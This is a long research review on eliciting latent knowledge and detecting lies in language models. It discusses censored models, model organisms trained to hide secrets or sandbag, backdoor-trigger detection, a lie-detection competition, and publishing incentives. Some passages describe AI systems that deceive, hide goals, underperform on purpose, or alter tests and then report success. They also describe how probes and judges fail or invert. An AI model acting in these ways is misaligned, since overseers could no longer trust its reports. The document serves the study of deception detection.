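Some models hide knowledge that no experimenter gave them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models picked up the facts during ordinary training and sometimes state them correctly, so the researchers know the knowledge is there. Their test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. The facts come from an uncensored model's answers, and a second model checked them.

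Having the model write the user's next message, which had worked well on the planted secrets, produced less honest answers than ordinary questioning. Filling the prompt with truthful answers to unrelated questions did work, and so did dropping the chat format and having the model continue a document that contrasts a censored AI with an unbiased one. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Training the smaller of two Qwen models on general examples of honesty raised the share of facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have been in the model already.

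Lie detection looked surprisingly easy here. A censored model rating its own answers detected lies almost as well as an uncensored one when the answers were presented as another model's. But the test may overstate how well all these methods work, because the researchers favored questions that the model sometimes answers truthfully over ones it always refuses.

| Testbed | What researchers put in | Basis for the labels | Best result | Main weakness |
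|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs of Roger and colleagues | Skill at predicting measurements | Whether the diamond is in the list | AUROC 0.93 | The model may not track the diamond |
| Quirky models of Mallen and colleagues | Bob's mistakes | Correct answers | 75% of the gap on hard questions | Results change with wording and training method |
| Secret-keepers of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* | A secret and a habit of denying it | The chosen secret | Over 90% success in two families | One round of narrow training |
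| *Liars' Bench* | Trained secrets, and prompts that invite lies | A belief shown in another context | Near chance in many settings | Doubtful beliefs and answer keys |
| Varied Deception, from Cooney and colleagues | Prompts that invite lies | Correct answer under a neutral prompt | Balanced accuracy up to 0.99, for the judge | Prompts may change the belief |
| Thirteen organisms of Cooney and colleagues | A hidden behaviour and reasoning about it | Belief visible in the reasoning | Balanced accuracy 0.82 for the judge, 0.65 for a probe | Selection favours the judge |
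| Pressure tests of Hopkins and colleagues | Mostly temptation | Neutral answer against pressured answer, reviewed by GPT-5 | AUROC 0.95 on familiar lies, 0.70–0.75 on new ones | Noisy labels |
| Censored models of Casademunt and colleagues | Nothing | Facts from an uncensored model | Facts revealed rose from 26% to 73% | Covers only secrets that sometimes leak |

### Are planted secrets stored differently?

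The main doubt about planted secrets is that a few hundred examples at the end of training may leave a mark unlike anything ordinary learning produces. A method could then find the mark and miss the kind of knowledge that matters. The failed first version of the Taboo models shows that this can happen. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites further evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, and that interpretability results can depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking how natural a model organism's activations look before using it as a test.

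Experiments on implanted facts support the same conclusion, though the results are mixed. Slocum and colleagues noticed that their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and they suspect that a probe used this to spot the false facts. They had tried to prevent such shortcuts by also implanting true facts, so that being implanted wouldn't by itself mark a fact as false. When they removed the true facts, the probe identified some of the falsehoods more easily, but others still passed as ordinary knowledge. So the probes tried so far can distinguish some implanted knowledge from natural knowledge, but not all of it.

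Training a model to hide knowledge can also damage that knowledge. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to overlook difficult security flaws in code while still reporting easy ones. Many did so, but none fully kept the ability to describe the difficult flaws, partly because the original model couldn't reliably find them either and partly because the judge was strict. If an elicitation method gets nothing out of such a model, the method may have failed, or the model may not have had the knowledge.

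The evidence doesn't show that planted secrets are always easier to find than natural ones, so failing on the testbeds isn't enough to rule a method out. Writing the user's message worked on planted secrets and failed on censored ones. But probes did badly on the thirteen organisms, and on one of the two censored models they did about as well as asking the model to rate its own answers. These comparisons involve different models and different subjects. The organisms lie about themselves, while a lie about Tiananmen Square is about the world. The difference in results may have more to do with the subject of the lie than with who put it there. Until someone separates the two, a score on planted secrets can't be treated as an upper or lower bound on performance on natural ones.

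### What evidence would settle it

A matched experiment could separate them. Researchers would teach copies of one model the same fact, each by a different route, such as ordinary documents early in training, a late round of fine-tuning, or a prompt. They would then teach all the copies to hide it in the same way and run the same methods on each. If the methods ranked in the same order every time, planted secrets would be a sound basis for choosing between them, even if the scores differed. The gender test by Cooney and colleagues, a small version of this with two routes and one secret, showed that the route can change a detector's score a great deal.

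If researchers taught every copy to hide the fact, the hiding would still be artificial. They also need cases where a model conceals something without being trained to and other evidence reveals the truth. For instance, a coding agent may report that its code passed the tests after altering them, and its logs may show the change. A team could tune its detector on model organisms, then test it unchanged on such reports. Fifty confirmed lies and fifty honest reports would be enough to distinguish a detector that catches nine in ten lies from one that catches half.

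About 25 researchers discussed tests of this kind in February 2026 at a workshop run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that a serious paper on detecting deception must explain how it established ground truth. The group that compared test designs gave its highest rating to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. The group rated simple instructed lies and sycophancy datasets much lower because it considered them too easy or too unlike realistic deception.

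Such a contest would test whether a method survives an opponent who is trying to beat it, which none of the testbeds above does. The doubt about planted secrets would remain, because the first team still has to plant one. That team also has to prove that its model holds the belief it is hiding, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this proof is itself a form of lie detection. The contest can therefore include only lies that at least one method can already expose. Cooney and colleagues suggest studying whether a belief that one method can verify also becomes easier for other methods to find. If it does, every testbed with verified beliefs makes detection look easier than it is, and researchers could estimate by how much.

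## How soon does a researcher find out that a method is wrong?

Critics who say that ELK research has poor feedback may mean that tests give results slowly, or that they give results quickly but measure the wrong thing. More computing power and automation can shorten the wait, but they don't help a researcher whose test measures something other than what the model knows.

The fastest way to find out that a method is wrong is to look for a counterexample on paper. A breaker who knows the game may need only an afternoon to find a case where a proposal fails, but the case doesn't show how often the method would fail in a real network. A constructed test uses a real network and takes hours or days to run, but its score means little unless the labels are right and the test resembles the cases that matter.

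The most relevant evidence would come from deployed models, but it may never arrive. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that people most need methods without labels where they can't check the answers. Suppose a company uses such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. The company would get no alerts if the method was broken, but it would also get none if the method worked and the AI system was obeying the law. It might not find out which was the case until something went badly wrong.

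### Searching for truth without labels

The history of contrast-consistent search shows how long a good score can mislead people. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and designed it to work without labels. It relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few features inside a language model other than truth to obey this rule.

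The method starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" Researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", run both texts through the model and record its activations. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising the last word. They then train a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

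(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let a probe give 0.5 to every answer, so the other term penalises that. We can calculate the loss without knowing the right answers. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

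Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so it can't be used to tell a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways round and kept the higher accuracy.

The researchers tested the method on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of those datasets. On the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained with correct labels. A smaller experiment looked even more promising. When the researchers filled the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe could apparently still read the model's latent knowledge when its answers got worse.

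Many people took this up. EleutherAI used the method as the basis for its own project on eliciting latent knowledge. A forum moderator later recalled dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction within a year or two.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

An early reanalysis compared the method with random, untrained probes. On some easy datasets the random probes averaged 75% accuracy, partly because the scoring flipped a probe's answers whenever that raised its score. One of the method's inventors replied that going from 75% to 95%, as trained probes did in some cases, still removed four-fifths of the errors. The reanalysis also found more than 20 probes that were about equally accurate but read entirely separate information. Unless these probes all sorted statements the same way, someone would have to work out which of them, if any, matched the model's beliefs.

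Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss has no special connection with truth. Take any way of dividing questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of words, and let *h* be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

(*h* − *h*)² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

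which is as low as the loss can go. A probe that counts words can therefore do as well as one that tracks truth. The theorem shows only that such probes exist, and a simple probe might be unable to express them or training might never find them. So Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, looked at what training finds in practice.

The researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes had classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but with these prompts their accuracy fell to 50%, and a substantial number of them predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

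One reader couldn't see how a probe could do this, since both texts in a pair contained the same extra word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would classify both texts as true and get a high loss. One of the paper's authors replied that the probe had learned a combination, treating "positive" as true in banana prompts and "negative" as true in shed prompts. Language models seem to represent such combinations in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

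Real data seldom contain randomly inserted words like "banana", so the researchers also inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion of the film. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude but not her answer. A talk about the paper, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes her as an anti-capitalist who gets every question about companies wrong and every other question right. About half the probes predicted Alice's answers. This is close to the human simulator, because the probe predicts what somebody would say, which is correct on most questions.

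Farquhar and colleagues had spent a lot of time on contrast-consistent search, hoping to build a deception detector with it. By the end, they thought it more than 95% likely that the method would not directly help with alignment, and about 70% likely that the wider family of consistency-based methods wouldn't either. They would reconsider if someone showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates.

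About a year passed between the original paper and this one, although the proof takes only a few lines and anyone could have written it in the first week. Researchers had little reason to look for it, given the scores. In the original datasets, the right answer was probably the most prominent difference between the texts, so a probe that detected truth would have scored the same as one that detected whatever was most prominent. Researchers needed a test in which the most prominent difference was something other than the right answer, and more computing on the old tests would not have given them one.

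Negative results can be slow to interpret too. Farquhar and colleagues tried to show that the method picks up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. They suggested that their idea might be wrong, the model might be too weak to notice the pattern, or their code might have a bug. Most of them still thought the idea was 90–95% likely to be right.

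### What later tests added

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge (2024)* was one of the later attempts to repair the method. It notes that subtracting averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. It therefore sorts the pairs into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster, which should also remove distractions such as "Banana".

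Canavan and colleagues found the underlying weakness in a much wider range of methods. They tested contrast-consistent search, related probes and prompting techniques on Llama 3.1 models. Some of these methods use no labels, while others are trained with labels on easy questions in the hope that they will also work on hard ones.

In one test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation mostly lowered it by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

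Methods also performed poorly when they learned from data in which 99% or 100% of the computer commands were safe. None of them separated malicious commands from safe ones with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on easy labelled questions from another subject reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. Lopsided training data reduced performance less on maths, where some methods worked at least as well when every solution they had learned from was wrong.

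Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but most were about equally confident in both. In their post on the research, they report that one prompting technique marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Combining methods sometimes helped, but never reliably.

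After three years of work, researchers had ways to detect when a label-free method fails to find truth because something else stands out more, but they had no label-free method that avoids this failure. Canavan and colleagues have released their data, so the next person to invent a label-free method can run these checks before publishing instead of waiting a year for someone else to think of them.

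### A new score every half hour

*Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection competition held mostly in July with a $50,000 prize pool, gave researchers much faster feedback. Cadenza Labs, which studies lie detection in AI, organized it with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large models for researchers who lack the hardware. Nine independent teams had prepared the data, which included lies that models told under instruction and lies by models that researchers had trained to deceive.

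Thirty teams signed up and 19 competed. They could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. In the black-box track, detectors could read the conversation, query the suspect model and call a trusted judge, the smaller model Qwen 3.5 9B. The white-box track added access to the suspect model's internals.

EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month. Its main detector hid the suspect's final reply while the judge answered the question from its own knowledge. The judge then rewrote the reply as a plain list of claims and decided whether it was honest or deceptive. It made this decision twice, with the two options in opposite orders, in case it favoured whichever came first. For the white-box version, the team also showed the suspect its own conversation as if it were auditing someone else's, and measured how strongly it leaned towards "no"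 when asked whether the reply was honest.

These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three families of models in the competition:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge (black-box) | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' best probe (white-box) | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organisers' judge had nearly solved Iris before anyone entered, so only Notus left much room to improve. EleutherAI's score on Notus rose from roughly chance to about 0.9 in a few weeks. Two researchers tried around 290 versions of their detectors, with coding agents doing much of the work. On the last day another team, SAIN, overtook them with about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track.

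Frequent scores can also lead researchers to choose a direction for the wrong reason. In the first week, a rival's black-box entry scored 0.90 in balanced accuracy against EleutherAI's 0.71, which encouraged EleutherAI to concentrate on black-box methods. The organisers disqualified the entry because it had used a stronger judge than the rules allowed, though EleutherAI's choice happened to work out well.

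The scores became less informative near the top of the table, where two detectors could score within a few thousandths of each other and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of lie. EleutherAI therefore assembled 6,168 examples from 28 sources and tested its detectors on them as well.

### Telling apart identical replies

A judge that answers the question itself may only be checking facts. EleutherAI devised an experiment to measure how much a judge can infer from its own knowledge. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They attached the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," to all 120 questions, so a judge could not identify the lies from the wording. The reply was a lie for the 60 questions the model could answer and honest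 for the other 60.

Three judges from different model families still separated the lies from the honest replies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. The researchers then removed the reply and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answer to the question. Its response predicted the labels about as well as the judges had. Whether Qwen could answer the question correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions the judge knew equally well, its verdicts were no longer distinguishable from chance.

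The judges had inferred what the suspect could answer from what they could answer themselves. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they tend to be able to answer the same questions. When one of these models couldn't answer a question, the other couldn't either about 96% of the time, although a model failed only about 23% of the questions overall. The judges scored at chance when a suspect denied something about itself, because they couldn't check the denial against general knowledge.

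White-box entries could use the same shortcut. The detector in Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* reads the activations of the trusted judge, a model that has no secret to hide.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried a similar test on the model's own activations. They took cases where Llama 3.3 70B had replied exactly "I do not know the answer." The model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer in 78 of these cases, but not in the other 112. To build a detector, they wrote the same denial after questions the model could certainly answer and after questions nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and took the average difference in activations. The detector scored 0.793, while 97.5% of random directions in the model's internal space scored below 0.733.

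The same approach worked on Mistral, barely worked on Qwen, and did not work on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies. So at least some models contain a detectable sign that they know an answer they are denying. But the lies and the honest denials were still responses to different questions, so part of the score may reflect differences between the questions.

### Probes that point the wrong way

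EleutherAI trained more than ten probes during the competition. They often did well on the practice data but fell to chance or below on the validation sets. The team later ran five of them on its larger collection of datasets. Each did very well on at least one dataset, and on at least one other it clearly scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. One of the organisers' probes scored only 0.338 on the Gemma part of Iris.

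An inverted probe is worse than a useless one if nobody notices, because it steers investigators away from the lies. A score far below 0.5 means the probe has picked up a real signal that accompanies lying in one setting and honesty in another. For instance, it might respond to denials of knowledge, which are lies when the model knows the answer and honest when it doesn't. Al Zami and colleagues saw this in a detector they built from role-playing characters who feign ignorance. On Llama, it flagged 88% of the lies in one test and 95% of the honest denials.

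EleutherAI's final white-box entry used a single probe, and only when the conversation involved tools and contained no claim that the judge could check. The team could see where the other probes failed because it had labels. An auditor with an unfamiliar model and no labels couldn't tell whether a probe's scores had reversed.

*Telling FIBS (2026)* reports more favourable results. It tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, comparing the models' denials of their own goal with honest answers about other goals. The median AUROC was 0.91, though all the probes scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on a model that deliberately fails maths questions. One of the eight models has its goal only when serving enterprise customers, so its denial is a lie to them but true for free users. The probe separated this denial from the model's honest answers about other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise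 customers and 0.745 for free users. A pure lie detector would have scored near 0.5 for free users, so the probe was evidently responding partly to the subject of the question, but much of the signal disappeared when the denial was true. The models' self-reports also reached a median of 0.91, so in this test reading their internals gave no clear advantage over asking them.

### The hidden test

The organisers decided the final ranking on ten datasets that no team had seen. Al Zami and colleagues later ran their own detectors on the data, but could read only eight of the datasets. The top white-box entry averaged 0.868 on those eight, compared with a best score of about 0.97 on the validation sets. The chance of wrongly ranking an honest answer above a lie therefore rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 13 in 100. Over-tuning may account for only part of the drop, because the datasets differ in difficulty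 and the same team may not have come top both times.

Scores also varied widely around the average. On two datasets, the best entries reached about 0.99. On conversations from Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which some players have secret roles and lie to protect them, no white-box entry scored above 0.610. Whether a player is lying depends on the course of the game and the player's purpose, which a judge can't look up.

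Al Zami and colleagues fixed their procedure before looking at the test data, so they could not tune it to that data. Their main detector had averaged 0.906 on the five public datasets they used for Llama. On the hidden data, which came from other models, it averaged 0.657 and would have finished 16th of 30. On one dataset it scored 0.189, a severe inversion. An ordinary probe, trained on the same statements made under honest and dishonest instructions, averaged 0.784 and would have finished fifth. EleutherAI's experience with probes had made that result hard to predict. The more elaborate detector's better public scores would have led a researcher to choose it over the probe.

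The winning white-box entry had the suspect model judge its own transcript. This is less open to the objection about shared knowledge, because the suspect presumably knows whatever it is hiding. But it may still be relying on clues in the text, and the method depends on the suspect judging itself honestly. EleutherAI had found self-judgement highly effective with Qwen but not with Gemma or Nemotron.

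Researchers therefore learn much sooner than in 2022 that a detector doesn't generalise. A hidden test can show in weeks what took a year to discover with contrast-consistent search. But the scores are a less reliable guide to latent knowledge. A high score on Iris shows mainly that a judge can recognise false statements about the world. The party game and the tests involving secrets about the model itself come closer to testing what only the suspect knows. The competition largely left out lies by omission in long tasks, which EleutherAI considers increasingly important.

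Test designers could reduce the role of shared knowledge by keeping only questions that the suspect can answer and the judge can't. Such questions are rare. If the judge fails 23% of trivia questions and the suspect knows 4% of those, finding 100 would mean asking about 11,000, which an automated pipeline could easily do. The judge would then be like a human overseeing a more knowledgeable system, but the researchers would have the answer key and so would still get a score the same day.

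## Is the work hard to publish?

Machine-learning reviewers can quickly judge a paper that reports a higher score on a standard benchmark. ELK researchers often produce other kinds of results, such as a case where a proposal fails, an argument about what should count as a lie, or an experiment in which a promising method didn't work. Critics say conferences undervalue such results, so even people who think the problem is important have a reason to work on something else.

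### How a publishing problem could shrink a field

Careers in machine learning depend heavily on publishing at a few large annual conferences, and much less on journals. A doctoral student often needs several accepted papers to get a good research job, so supervisors have reason to suggest topics that reviewers like. Researchers usually post a preprint, a version that no reviewer has approved, months before a conference publishes the paper.

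Even a modest disadvantage in acceptance rates compounds when a student needs several papers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a benchmark paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each submission, a negative result has a 15% chance, and the student can submit each paper three times. The benchmark paper then has a 58% chance of being published and the negative result 39%. If the student writes three papers and a job requires all three to be published, the chance of qualifying is about 19% with benchmark papers and 6% with negative results.

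Early success also tends to bring better jobs, stronger collaborators and more readers for later work. If few students succeed by working on a topic, few professors will later teach it and few reviewers will understand it.

Luck plays a large part in whether a paper is accepted, whatever its topic. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the biggest conferences, had two committees independently judge a tenth of the submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, while random decisions would have produced a figure of 77.5%. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that reviewers dislike a subject. But a student in the final year may not have time to keep resubmitting, as a researcher with a permanent job can.

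### Where eight works appeared

The publication record gives the critics some support:

| Work | Main contribution | First posted | Venue | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, the original ELK report | Problem, proposals and counterexamples | December 2021 | None; a Google document and forum post | – |
| Burns and colleagues | Method | 7 December 2022 | ICLR 2023 | 5 months |
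| Levinstein and Herrmann | Negative results and philosophy | 30 June 2023 | *Philosophical Studies*, July 2025 | 2 years |
| Roger and colleagues | Benchmark | 29 August 2023 | None listed | – |
| Mallen and colleagues | Testbed and methods | December 2023 | COLM 2024 | 10 months |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Theorem and negative results | 15 December 2023 | None listed | – |
| Smith and colleagues | Critique of evaluation methods | 2025 | None listed | – |
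| Friedl and colleagues | Definitions and theorems | 10 June 2026 | None listed | – |

The critics' best example is contrast-consistent search. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted Burns and colleagues' paper on the method as a poster. The paper's abstract gives an average gain in accuracy, which reviewers can easily compare with other methods. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the method has no special connection with truth, but their preprint still has no listed venue after three years. Someone who read only conference proceedings could find the method and miss the refutation.

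Other works fit their account less well. Roger and colleagues built four datasets for comparing methods, the kind of work conferences supposedly want, yet their paper has no listed venue either. Levinstein and Herrmann combined failed experiments with an argument about the nature of belief, and a well-known philosophy journal published their paper. Their two-year delay probably overstates how long the reviewers took, because the article's identifier dates from 2023. The paper probably spent most of that time waiting for a place in an issue.

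Two of the three works that offer a method or a benchmark appeared at a conference. Of the five that consist mainly of arguments, theorems or negative results, one appeared in a journal. Assigning three publications at random among the eight works would give the methods and benchmarks at least two of them about 29% of the time (16 of the 56 possible assignments). The difference is in the direction the critics expect, but eight works are too few to show much.

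Reviewers are not known to have rejected any of these eight works for being negative, conceptual or hard to score. They may still disfavor such work, since authors seldom announce rejections and may not submit a paper they expect to fail. Some authors also had little need to publish at a conference, because ARC employed its own researchers and the critique of deception detectors came from a team at Google DeepMind. The impossibility paper is only six months old, so its lack of a venue is little evidence that it was hard to publish.

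### Influence without a conference

Research can change other people's work without being formally published. The Alignment Research Center used the forum post about its report to advertise jobs and invite questions. One reader, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, said most of the report's value came from seeing the builder–breaker method in use. Another considered the post one of the most important of 2021. Within two years, researchers had turned the vault story into a benchmark and built the quirky models to test ELK methods.

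The DeepMind critique also led to the kind of correction that peer review is meant to produce. Samuel Marks, responding to Smith and colleagues, said that a recent paper on evaluating lie detectors had originally used a wrong definition of lying, which was corrected after their criticism.

The measurement-tampering benchmark had less success. A forum reviewer who had found it useful was disappointed that the paper had only two citations at the time and nobody on the forum seemed to be using the datasets. The reviewer thought some of the tasks were convoluted and the definition of tampering was slippery, and suggested that cleaning up the paper and submitting it to a conference would probably have helped. Conference reviewers might have made the authors fix these problems, and acceptance would have shown the benchmark to people who don't read safety forums.

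Acceptance alone wouldn't have guaranteed it an audience, though. Among papers at twelve major conferences in 2016, the most cited 1% received 52.7% of the citations, and the bottom half received 2.8%.

### Does safety research need a score?

A series of forum posts in 2022 argued that safety researchers should adapt to the way machine learning works. It argued that the field advances once somebody turns a vague problem into a number. Researchers can then compare very different methods, notice small improvements and build on them, without waiting for human judges, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent. The series recommended defining a good metric as the first step on any new problem.

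It also gave reasons to doubt theory. In the 1980s many researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics, but this didn't solve the problem and the field eventually changed course. Theorists still struggle to explain why many deep-learning techniques work, even with hindsight, so designing a safety method from theory alone seemed unlikely to work. New techniques also regularly make old ones obsolete. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could have built a lasting dataset, or trained students who would have become professors by 2022, but could hardly have invented a method that would still be useful by then.

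This advice is nearly the opposite of ARC's approach, because a method that fails less often scores better on a benchmark but gets no credit for that in the builder–breaker game.

One reader objected that the argument reduces AI safety to finding good metrics for safe behaviour. This objection is serious for ELK, where finding a good metric is much of the problem because the ground truth is missing.

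Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed more narrowly that researchers who look for hidden flaws in models should give their tools to an automated auditor and measure how much more often it succeeds with them on a standard set of test models. People who design neural networks can tell whether a change has worked by measuring how well the network predicts text. Alignment researchers often learn little more than how well other people receive their paper. A small group of prominent people then decides what seems important, and newcomers don't know what to work on.

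Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that great science often introduces new concepts, and that no number can compare these with the concepts they replace. If physicists after Galileo had focused on improving a score, they wouldn't have known which score would lead to later discoveries. Ngo thought it was healthy for newcomers to a confusing field to be unsure what to do, and warned that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people.

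Marks agreed with that warning but was defending only one particular metric. Another commenter pointed out that people have to rely more on prominent researchers' opinions when they can't easily check results, so better tests would reduce the field's reliance on those opinions. A more sceptical reader said that even if an auditor found every planted flaw, that wouldn't show a new model was safe, since a capable system might exploit whatever the test didn't measure.

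The history of ELK supports Ngo's view of the early stage. The 2021 report could not have included a score, because its main achievement was to describe the problem that later researchers tried to measure. Requiring every project to improve a benchmark would have excluded that report, even though it led to some of the later benchmarks. The 2022 series allows for such early work, since it describes ideas passing from writers and philosophers to scientists who can test them.

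Ngo's warning about bad metrics also proved right for contrast-consistent search, but it took a better test to expose the mistake. This is a reason to distrust a single score and to pay people to look for flaws in popular tests, but it doesn't show that measurement is useless in this field.

### What money can change

ELK work is hard to publish partly because of the problem itself. New reviewing rules can't create labels for a model's beliefs, and claims that are more certain than a paper's labels allow deserve criticism. But researchers can still publish a well-supported negative result or a clear account of why a test fails. Whether such a paper helps someone's career depends on institutions, which funders can influence in several ways.

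Funders can pay for the work directly. Levinstein and Herrmann had support from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both fund AI safety work, and from a Mellon fellowship. The Center for AI Safety let them use its computers, and the researchers behind one of the methods they criticised shared code and data. This support let Levinstein and Herrmann spend time on a negative result without depending on a machine-learning conference to reward it.

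Prizes can also reward work that doesn't fit a conference. ARC paid for proposals that were hard to break, and Aletheia's Quest ranked lie detectors within weeks. Neither kind of prize fully replaces publication, because a university hiring committee may not know what winning means. Organisers could help by publishing the entries with reviews from outside experts.

Funders can also pay for the benchmarks that make ordinary papers possible. In the discussion of Marks's post, one researcher estimated that an early test model with a hidden objective had taken 8–12 months of full-time work, of which about 30% probably went on developing and checking the training technique. They guessed that another model of similar quality would take 1.5–3 months. By March 2026, *AuditBench* offered 56 models with hidden behaviours and an automated agent for comparing auditing tools. This gives a doctoral student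 a score to improve, although the doubts about planted secrets still apply to such scores.

Publishing negative results requires less new infrastructure. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal founded in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and doesn't require a record score. The International Conference on Machine Learning has had a position paper track since 2024 that would suit a critique like DeepMind's. A funder could pay independent teams to test each prominent new method within a month or two and submit whatever they find to outlets like these.

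University hiring will change more slowly than any of this, so the objection matters more to some funders than to others. A foundation that can pay experienced researchers for several years has little reason to reject an ELK project because it may be hard to publish. One that funds doctoral students should take the risk seriously, and could ask each student to combine a conceptual question with a benchmark or experiment that would be publishable whatever the result.

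## Does changing the question make it easier?

Part of the difficulty may lie in how ARC posed the problem. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor thought ELK made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. If ARC posed the problem badly, a better question might be easier to answer and still address the danger.

Researchers can also make a question easier by leaving out its hard part. To check for this, they can ask whether fully answering the new question would produce methods that catch tampering no human could detect, such as a theft that leaves a flawless image on every camera. If not, the question may still be worth answering, but the answer wouldn't solve ELK.

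### Looking for the normal reason

After its contest in early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved away from training reporters. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, it proposed finding out why the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond, then checking whether the same reason applies in each new case.

The overseers would start with cases in which they are sure that nobody tampered with anything. Suppose that in those cases the picture stays the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but this explanation no longer holds. It would fail even if the fake were identical down to the atom, because the atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, whereas here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

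Let *f(x)* measure how strongly the predictor forecasts a visible diamond in situation *x*, and let *E[f]* be its average over the trusted cases. For a new situation *x\**, researchers ask how much of the difference *f(x\*)* − *E[f]* the normal reasons account for. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary, whereas a standard anomaly detector looks for inputs that are themselves unusual.

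If this approach fully succeeded, it would catch the flawless theft, because people would only have to supply enough cases without tampering, not recognise tampering themselves. They also no longer need to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, since "the diamond is there" now means that the picture has its usual cause.

The plan depends on having explanations. For ARC, these are heuristic arguments of the kind mathematicians use to guess whether a statement is true, rather than proofs. For example, if prime numbers were scattered at random with their known density, there would be infinitely many pairs that differ by two. This argument assumes that whether a number is prime is independent of whether its neighbours are, and someone who finds a connection can correct it. ARC believes that every surprising pattern in a computation has an explanation of this kind, an idea it calls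 the no-coincidence principle.

Anomaly detection also gave experimenters something to test. They can train a network to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, then score a detector by whether it flags inputs containing the trigger. They can also use the quirky models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all models and tasks. The paper suggests that such detectors might be good enough when little is at stake.

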